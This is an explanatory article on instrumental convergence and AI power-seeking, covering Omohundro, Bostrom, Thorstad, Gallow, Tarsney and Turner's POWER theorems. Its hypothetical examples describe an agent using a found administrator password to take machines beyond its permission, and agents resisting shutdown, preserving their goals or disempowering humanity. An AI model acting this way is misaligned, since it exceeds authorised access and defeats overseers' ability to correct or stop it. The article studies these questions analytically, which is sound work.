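# Instrumental convergence and the overuse of power-seeking by AI systems

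## The basic claim and what counts as overuse

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different purposes will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals help with almost anything. For example, a person who wants a boat and a person who wants to open a clinic may both start by saving money. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because it lets people predict some of a system's behavior without knowing its final goal. Researchers most often predict that capable systems will try to stay in operation, gather resources and keep their options open, and they now group these aims under the word "power".

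An AI system overuses power-seeking if it seeks more power than best serves its own goal. It would then fail by its own standard, like someone who saves for a boat until they are too old to sail.

### Agents, goals and training

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, as a person does when planning a journey. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) applies the word to AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A developer can build such an agent around a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The surrounding software takes a user's objective in plain language, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

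A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is the final goal and the ticket is instrumental. If her sister decides to come to her instead, she no longer needs the ticket. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference entry, explains that everyone on an aeroplane bought a ticket because, in that particular case, it led where they wanted to go. It warns against concluding that passengers have a separate urge to buy tickets and would take any ticket on offer.

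A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, such as "take an umbrella when the forecast is for rain." A reward function assigns a score to each state or action. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score the results with a reward function, and adjust the policy to make actions that led to high scores more frequent. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting at the kerb will start sitting at kerbs. The owner cannot tell from the sitting alone whether the dog expects a biscuit or has formed a habit, and has to stop giving biscuits to find out.

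Theorists also represent an agent's final goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average score, weighted by probability. Training a system on a reward function does not guarantee that the system's goals will match that function.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

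Two papers set the terms of the discussion. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts six of them:

- to improve itself
- to be rational
- to preserve its utility function
- to prevent counterfeit utility
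- to protect itself
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained the reasoning with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A better search algorithm would improve every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that slightly altered its goal would spoil every later game, so it also has reason to study its own design and set out its goals clearly before it changes anything.

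An agent has a reason to be rational because inconsistent preferences waste resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by its own values. Counterfeit utility is a separate hazard. If a game-playing robot's goal were to increase its internal count of wins, it could raise the number without ever playing. A robot whose goal is to win actual games has a reason to guard against this shortcut.

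The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that "there are some instrumental goals likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent". His fuller statement adds that attaining these goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. The thesis therefore combines a claim about what is useful to agents with a prediction about what they will do. The prediction doesn't specify how much power they will pursue, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats this gap as decisive for arguments about catastrophe.

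Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of that skill and care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Instrumental convergence still lets us predict some of the behavior of an agent this different from humans.

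Bostrom objected to the word "drive", though, because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists through willpower. Most people file tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to file taxes. On Bostrom's account, convergence concerns reasons, which lapse when the circumstances behind them change, whereas an urge can persist.

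### Why survival, goals and resources

An agent can have a reason to survive without fearing death. If its goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios it can help achieve that goal if it is still running but not if someone has switched it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument. But Bostrom pointed out that a software agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

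An agent with a final goal would have reason to protect that goal. If an agent that loves books later acquired the goal of burning them, its actions would then be worse, by its present goal, than doing nothing. Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival in this sense, but he listed exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a bargain, or delete part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

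The argument also depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument for reinforcement learning and looked for situations where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it held by then could gain by switching to an easier goal.

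The argument is clearest for resources, since acting and computing both take time, space, matter and energy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes how the chess robot would seek computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. It would break into computers and rob banks to get them, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Bostrom extended the argument to agents with local concerns. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build computers and defences for that planet.

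Bostrom acknowledged that this argument assumes expansion is easy. Gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals have already claimed them. Knowledge and intelligence also take resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use.

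He also described an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then to check the checks, and so on indefinitely. Each round adds less than the one before, but the agent has reason to continue as long as using extra resources has no relevant downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility. So seeking vast resources, even if it looks absurd to an onlooker, does not by itself show that an agent is acting against its own goal.

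### How "power" became the umbrella term

Tarsney observes that neither founding paper makes much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers adopted it because it covers most of the items on the earlier lists. An agent that survives has at least some ability to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better reasoning all add to that ability. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which researchers have defined mathematically in several competing ways. Resources, access, influence and continued operation are forms of power.

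In the literature on instrumental convergence, power-seeking is any action to gain or keep power, including small amounts of it such as a spare hour, a door key or a larger computing budget. The term can mislead newcomers because "power" ordinarily suggests domination, but most power-seeking is routine. Its opposite is power-using, which means spending time or resources on the final goal itself. Anyone with a job to finish must at some point switch from seeking power to using it.

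### Optimal power-seeking, overuse and overreach

Suppose an agent's final goal is to deliver a report on traffic accidents within ten hours, as its operators instructed. The analysis takes twelve hours on the one machine it has. The agent may request more machines, one at a time, through an approved form. Each request takes an hour, during which no analysis runs, and the operators grant every request. The work divides evenly between machines.

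If the agent makes no requests, it finishes after twelve hours, which is too late. With one request, it spends an hour asking and six hours computing, so it finishes after seven. With either two or three requests, it finishes after six. After that, each additional machine saves less time than it takes to obtain. With eight requests the agent would need nine hours and twenty minutes, and with nine it would miss the deadline by twelve minutes.

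Agent (a) makes two requests, runs the analysis and delivers the report. Seeking power was the right choice, because the agent could not have delivered on time without the additional machines. This is optimal power-seeking, which means seeking as much power as best serves the agent's goal and no more.

Agent (b) keeps filling in the form until the deadline passes, and ends with more computing power than agent (a) ever had but no report. This is overuse, and it is a failure even without considering human interests, because the agent's own goal was the report and a better option was open to it throughout.

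Agent (c) finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, takes over two machines that nobody granted it, and delivers the report early. It may have served its own goal better than (a) did, but it was wrong to go beyond its permission. This is overreach, which means seeking more power or access than the people who set the task authorised, whether or not this serves the agent's goal.

| What the agent does | Serves its own goal | Authorised |
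|---|---|---|
| (a) Requests the machines it needs, then delivers | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Requests machines until the deadline passes | No | Yes |
| (c) Takes machines nobody granted, then delivers | Often | No |
| Takes machines nobody granted until the deadline passes | No | No |

An agent can commit both errors at once, as the last row shows, but each error needs its own test because overreach depends on what people permitted, while overuse depends on the agent's goal.

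The second test is harder to apply. If agent (b) valued machines for their own sake, collecting them would have served its goal, and the problem would be intrinsic power-seeking instead. GreaterWrong makes a similar point about a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a powerful agent with a trivial goal. If it also wanted resources for their own sake, it might keep them instead of turning them into paperclips. The test must also exclude bad luck. An agent that asks for one machine on good evidence, then waits nine hours because the form is broken, made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

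### Why the distinction matters

The classic worry is that an AI will competently seek power in pursuit of a bad goal. Omohundro's point was that such a goal can look harmless. His chess robot has no malice, but its goal leaves out everything people care about except chess. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people while that yields the most digits, then turn on them once it expects to get more digits by destroying them. In both examples, seeking power is the right choice given the agent's goal, so greater skill makes the agent more dangerous.

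Greater skill should reduce overuse, because a better planner in the position of agent (b) would have stopped asking. For the same reason, the instrumental convergence thesis alone does not predict overuse. GreaterWrong compares convergent strategies to how a strong chess program treats its pawns. The program usually protects them, so an observer might infer that this is a rule, but it gives up a pawn as soon as that improves its chance of checkmate. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal while the factory still had paperclips to make.

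Overuse must therefore have another source, most likely learning. The same entry mentions that a system can come to seek resources without insight: programmers add computing power, the system does better, and training reinforces the related policies. Natural selection similarly shaped human curiosity, which people want to satisfy for its own sake as well as for other ends. A strategy learned this way can carry over to situations where the reason for it is missing. If the traffic analysis had needed 400 hours on one machine, making nineteen requests would have been the fastest course. An agent trained only on jobs of that size could do the same for the twelve-hour job and still be filling in forms at the deadline.

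This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats that problem and the classical argument as separate explanations of where unwanted goals come from. Overuse can be a narrower problem, since the system may have exactly the final goal its designers intended and only its strategy may be inappropriate.

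Agents (b) and (c) therefore need different remedies. Tighter passwords would have stopped agent (c) but not agent (b), which used the approved form every time. Better planning might correct agent (b), but it would make agent (c) more effective. Agent (b) also shows that an agent with a harmless goal can still overuse power-seeking. Even though it fails by its own goal, it can still harm others, because when the deadline passes it is holding machines that other people may need.

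## Deciding which version of the thesis an argument relies on

The instrumental convergence thesis is a family of claims, some much stronger than others, but writers on AI risk often cite it as if it were one claim. Good evidence for a weak version can then make a conclusion that needs a strong version look better supported than it is.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. All three concern things such as power and resources.

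- Goal Realization: these things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

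Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is therefore true of money but gives no reason to predict the robbery. Goal Pursuit is also true in a mild form, since Thorstad hopes to receive his pay every month. Far fewer people pursue money in ways that greatly harm others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Most people would find such control unappealing even if they expected to succeed in gaining it.

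Each step therefore needs its own premises. To conclude that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it, one has to show that its other goals would not outweigh the gain, and that it pursues goals consistently enough for this kind of reasoning to predict its behavior. To conclude that its power-seeking would lead to catastrophe, one also has to show that the agent would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

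It is easy to move from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit without noticing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states the thesis as the claim that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, which is Goal Realization. It then quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and infers that even a system with the simple goal of fetching coffee would pursue survival, which is Goal Pursuit. That step is small if coffee is the system's only goal, but if the system has several goals, whether the step holds depends on what the system would have to give up to survive.

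Thorstad mainly criticizes an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that people will build powerful misaligned agents, that some of these will seek power over humans, and that the problem will grow until it disempowers all of humanity. Thorstad argues that the final stage requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith may not need a thesis that strong, since Catastrophic Goal Pursuit covers a wide range of agents and one sufficiently capable system could be enough. But a defender who appeals to one unusual system can no longer rely on a thesis about agents in general, and has to explain why people would build and deploy that kind of system.

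The usual explanation is that the agent's goals will differ from what people want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument works only if the agent either cares far too little about human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or cares so much about something else that achieving it outweighs disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping.

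Russell's example of such an agent is a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living human tumors so it can run its trials faster. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model he described as far from the best, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds. His test suggests that a language model can recognise the unstated limits of an instruction. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because a model can name the right choice in a conversation without giving anything up.

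### Gallow's test with random desires

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" is ambiguous. It can mean that success would benefit the agent or that trying is the agent's best option, and only the second gives reason to expect the agent to try.

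Some people reply that gaining resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis does not give us. His answer is only partly convincing, because how long a task takes and how often it fails depend on skill as well as desires. Greater skill therefore reduces the drawbacks of gaining power for any agent that dislikes delay or failure.

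Gallow then tests the prediction on terms that favor Bostrom. He assumes that a superintelligent agent has desires and chooses rationally, and that an observer who knows nothing about those desires should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He gives every way the world might turn out (every "world", for short) a score for how well it satisfies the agent. The draw meets three conditions:

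- The expected score is the same for every world.
- A world is as likely to score a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how the agent scores some worlds gives no information about how it scores the others.

Under these conditions, an agent making a one-off choice between any two acts, such as seizing a power station and watering a garden, is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others. If the scores of all worlds follow the same bell curve, it is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance.

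An act with one certain result has an expected utility equal to a single random score, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages many scores, so it tends to land near the middle and is seldom the highest. Gallow shows that the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.5 for four.

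The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three such acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with *n* acts available, the agent chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. The bias is not specifically towards seeking power. Gallow suggests that it may even make an agent less likely to improve itself, since the agent cannot foresee what it will choose once its thinking has changed.

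Two more biases appear when one choice leads to others. One is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent's scores for them come from the same distribution, the first prize is its favorite only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten.

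The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose that if it changes them, it will then pick outcome *a*, but if it keeps them, it can pick either *a* or *b* by its present standards. There are three possible results: changing its desires and picking *a*, keeping them and picking *a*, and keeping them and picking *b*. Keeping its desires therefore gives the agent two chances to beat the result of changing them. If the scores for all three results are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

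Gallow denies that these biases amount to dangerous power-seeking. A bias towards more choices is not even a bias towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. The bias favors roulette, because more plans begin that way. Wiping out humanity could leave an agent with fewer choices, since other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on it. The attempt could also leave much to chance, because its course might depend on how people responded.

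He adds that an act can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone picking a number between one and one billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that scores are independent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one, and if desires follow such patterns, resources might help satisfy them far more reliably than Gallow's model implies. In a GreaterWrong discussion of a draft, Gallow said that anyone who objects to his distribution should explain which one to use instead. This is fair because people who claim that power helps with "most" goals also need some way of counting goals.

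Other philosophers doubt even the part of the thesis that Gallow accepts. He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and casts doubt on whether existing accounts of promotion support the dangerous version.

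### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney tries to recover what is right in the thesis. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some forks are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. When an agent chooses a strategy, it in effect picks a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Every position in the tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries, and an agent has more power when that set is wider.

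Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random under three conditions. The draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. But because his first condition treats all outcomes alike, he cannot assume that similar outcomes get similar utilities either.

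He then defines three strengths of convergence. Each describes how a random agent chooses between two positions when one ranks higher on some scale, such as power. Each must hold for every draw that meets the conditions.

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- Strict: the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- Absolute: the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

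Whether power is a convergent goal then depends on how one defines it. Tarsney offers four definitions:

| Definition | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | X extends the set of lotteries at Y in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes at Y | Weak |
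| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes at Y | Strict |

For example, suppose an agent will decide what a town builds on an empty plot. From position Y it can choose a park or a library, and from position X it can also choose a pool. If the pool is its favorite, which happens one time in three, it goes to X. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall it goes to X two times in three, so convergence is strict but not absolute.

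Now suppose that the agent can raise the chance of any one building to 50% if it is at Y and to 90% if it is at X, with the remaining probability split evenly among the others. Every agent that prefers some buildings to others goes to X. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work this way, because they help an agent get whatever it wants.

Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can either accept a fixed lottery that favors outcome A over outcome B, or move to a position where it chooses between two lotteries that both favor B over A. Outcome C is equally likely in all three lotteries. The position with the choice gives more power by permuted inclusion, but the extra lottery helps only agents that prefer B, and they would have chosen that position even without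 it. A random agent is therefore still equally likely to choose either option.

### Where power cannot be ranked

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair and still predict, even weakly, what a random agent will choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions where some goals favor one and other goals favor the other. With ten possible outcomes, position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each.

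An agent that is easy to please finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good. It always gets a good outcome from position A, but only eleven times in twelve from position B. An agent that is hard to please finds one outcome good and the rest worthless. It has a 25% chance of getting that outcome from position B, but only about 11% from position A.

Tarsney's conditions allow the draw to favor either type of agent almost every time. Without knowing more about the goals, nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose, so calling either position "more powerful" does not help predict the agent's behavior.

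We can better predict what an agent will do when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, and many would take large risks to get it. Tarsney shows that the appeal of power falls only gradually as it becomes less than absolute, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

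Tarsney allows for exceptions where seeking power has serious drawbacks or the agent's prospects are already good. The second exception applies in the ten-outcome decision if the agent is easy to please. It would decline a new position that let it secure any outcome with 99% probability, because position A already guarantees it a good outcome. An agent that is hard to please would gain hugely from the new position. Tarsney also accepts that the thesis may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

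### How each side can answer the other

Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Having an ability with no drawbacks can't leave an agent worse off, and this is equally true of the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that even his simplest results have consequences. If one position extends another in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more extensive position. The results also cover familiar cases such as survival. An agent that stays in operation can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival usually adds options without removing any.

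But doing nothing and being switched off are the same only if the agent does not care how an outcome comes about, and Gallow allows agents to care. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to turn people's atoms into something else. In Gallow's model, different acts never lead to the same world, so Tarsney's definitions of inclusion and interiority never apply to those acts.

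Tarsney concedes that an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, and that no goal would then be absolutely convergent. But he suspects that the weaker forms would survive, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think an attraction to power as likely as an aversion. This defence works only while the observer knows nothing about the agent. Developers train AI systems on particular data and rewards, which could make either attraction or aversion more common.

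Tarsney and Gallow both find that random goals favor positions with more options, but they disagree about what follows. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. His model does not establish such a chance, because it compares only two positions at a time. A real agent has a great many options, and a small bias towards one of them can leave its probability low, as Gallow's example of picking a number shows.

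Tarsney was also responding to Thorstad's 2024 paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that earlier mathematical results did not prove the general claim, and offers his own as more general, but they mostly concern Goal Pursuit. His argument about near-absolute power comes closest to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it does not show that agents would seek such power no matter what they had to sacrifice. Thorstad's bank example fits the exception for power that requires sacrifice, because someone who values other people's welfare counts harm to them as a sacrifice.

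Another question is whether one agent's power comes at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's power. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves it to future work to establish when seeking power means disempowering others.

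The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace part of the confusion to three meanings of "power":

- Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens, like a chess player who controls the center of the board.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals, as judged by someone who does not know which goal the agent has.

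Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents to seek goal-robust power, but resource control is what threatens people directly, and an agent can seek the first without seeking the second. They suggest that most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States because the job would get in the way of what they want. They still put the chance that an advanced AI pursues power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, a personal estimate rather than a result of their argument.

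None of these arguments predicts overuse, since Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that chooses rationally by its own standards.

### A checklist for judging an argument

Suppose someone argues that an AI agent which orders a hospital's supplies will try to take over the hospital's whole budget, because more money would help it keep the shelves full. Four questions show what is missing:

1. Which claim does the argument need? The reason it gives supports Goal Realization, but the conclusion is a prediction about what the agent will do. The argument must also show that the agent has no other goal, such as following the hospital's rules, that would outweigh the extra money.
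2. Which agents is it about? The prediction could concern an ideally rational agent that cares only about full shelves, an agent with random goals, or a system that developers trained in a particular way. For the trained system, what it learned to do about money matters more than what most possible agents would do.
3. How much power does it involve, and of what kind? A request for 5% more money is power-seeking, but it is a long way from control of the budget, which is itself a long way from the disempowerment of humanity.
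4. What is the alternative? If the shelves are already full, or if staff would switch the agent off for trying, it may do better by its own goal to place the next order.

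## Reading the mathematical results on power-seeking

When writers on AI risk mention a proof that AI systems will tend to seek power, they usually mean one of three papers from 2019 to 2023, each extending the one before. Few people dispute the proofs themselves. Critics, who now include the lead author of the first two papers, dispute what the proofs count and whether they describe the systems developers train.

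### The model behind the proofs

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out the first formal theory of which actions tend to be best across many goals. Later papers usually cite the final version, from 2021. Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent step-by-step choice. The world is in one of a limited number of states, and the agent can see which one. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent collects a state's reward whenever it is in that state.

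The discount rate, written γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.001 now if γ is 0.5, and about 0.35 if γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as those one step away. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total from every state.

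Turner and colleagues fix the states and the possible moves between them, then ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have. Their results therefore describe perfect planners in small, fully visible worlds.

### The POWER formula

The paper measures an agent's power with a quantity written in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

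The terms are easiest to read from the inside out:

- s is the state the agent is in, and R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution.
- V\*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy for R earns from s onwards. It is high if s is a good starting point for that goal.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent receives it whatever it does next.
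- The average over R replaces a single goal with a range of goals.
- (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the same scale as the rewards. If every later state paid 1, the discounted total would be γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The multiplier cancels that growth.

POWER is therefore the average reward per step that a perfect planner could expect from the next step onwards if it learned its goal only on arriving in s. The average gives more weight to earlier steps when γ is low.

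A state's POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The formula also assumes perfect planning, which can give odd results. For example, some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, so that an agent gains POWER by learning how its world works.

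### A room and a shutdown state

Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays for good, or a room. From the room it must go to one of three other states, and it can stay in any of those for good. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward at every later step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. From the room, the agent goes to whichever of the three lasting states has the highest reward and stays there. The highest of three such random rewards averages 3/4, so the POWER of the room is 3/4. Both figures hold at any discount rate.

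As discounting vanishes, the single step spent in the room stops mattering, and the optimal move is the one that leads to the lasting state with the highest reward. Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering the room is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions and shutting down is optimal for 1/4. If the agent discounts the future, the step in the room matters more, and entering the room is optimal for 1/2 + γ/4 of reward functions, or 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and 62.5% when γ is 0.5.

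Two different quantities equal 3/4 here: the average reward a planner can expect from the room, and the share of goals for which entering it is the right move.

For the remaining quarter of reward functions, the agent does best to shut down at once, however much POWER the room offers, so a rule of always entering the room would be a mistake. The theorems do not predict overuse, because an optimal policy enters the room only when that is best under its own reward function.

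### The two theorems and the meaning of "most"

The general results compare the options that different states offer, and they do not need rewards to be independent or evenly spread. Turner and colleagues list, for each policy, how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. A state's options are all the lists available from that state. State A offers at least as many options as state B if swapping the names of some states turns B's set of lists into a subset of A's.

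The first main theorem is that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. The second is about two actions, each leading to a region that the agent can enter only by taking that action now. If one region contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger region is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other action, whatever the discount rate.

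Both theorems use "most" in a special sense. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 0.9 and the three lasting states beyond the room 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. As discounting vanishes, this agent prefers to shut down. But of the 24 ways to arrange the same four numbers among the four states, 6 put the 0.9 on shutdown and 18 put it somewhere beyond the room. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favor the larger set of options, they mean that, whichever numbers one starts with, at least as many arrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The theorems therefore allow ties.

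The requirement that options match is hard to satisfy exactly. Even the room example fails it, because the agent spends a step in the room before it reaches a lasting state. For agents that do not discount future reward, the paper proves a version with a looser requirement, which ignores such intermediate steps and compares only the lasting patterns the agent can settle into. These agents therefore tend to avoid ending up in any particular state they could never leave, and shutdown is usually such a state.

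The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost touches them. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the game but replace the usual scoring with arbitrary rewards for states. Dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings reachable. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

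Even in this model, moving towards more POWER is sometimes suboptimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. POWER is an average across goals, so a state can score somewhat higher and still be the wrong next step for most of them.

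Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents. They only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also note that some arrangements of the rewards are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good ones.

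### Agents that do not plan perfectly

Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaced optimality with a property called retargetability. The property is defined for any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it choose from the first set, rearranging that setting can make it choose from the second.

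The simplest example is Pac-Man with three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and an agent that picks the best ending chooses death in two cases and survival in four. An agent that always picked the worst ending would also survive in four of the six cases, so the result does not require the agent to pick the best one. The theorem does not apply to an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its utilities are, because that agent is not retargetable.

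The 2022 theorem also gives a stronger result. If a procedure has *n* separate rearrangements that turn any choice of the smaller set into a choice of the larger one, at least *n* times as many settings favor the larger set. In the room example, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for any of three lasting states, which explains the three-to-one ratio.

The paper's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which a player avoids traps and collects items such as keys and swords. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end, and ask whether training would produce a policy that leaves the first room. They answer by reasoning about the algorithms instead of running an experiment.

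DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out of the first room. No set of item rewards would make it leave, so it is not retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find both the key in the first room and a sword further on. If its policy stayed in the first room to get the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave. Go-Explore, an algorithm that records promising places and returns to them, should be even more retargetable.

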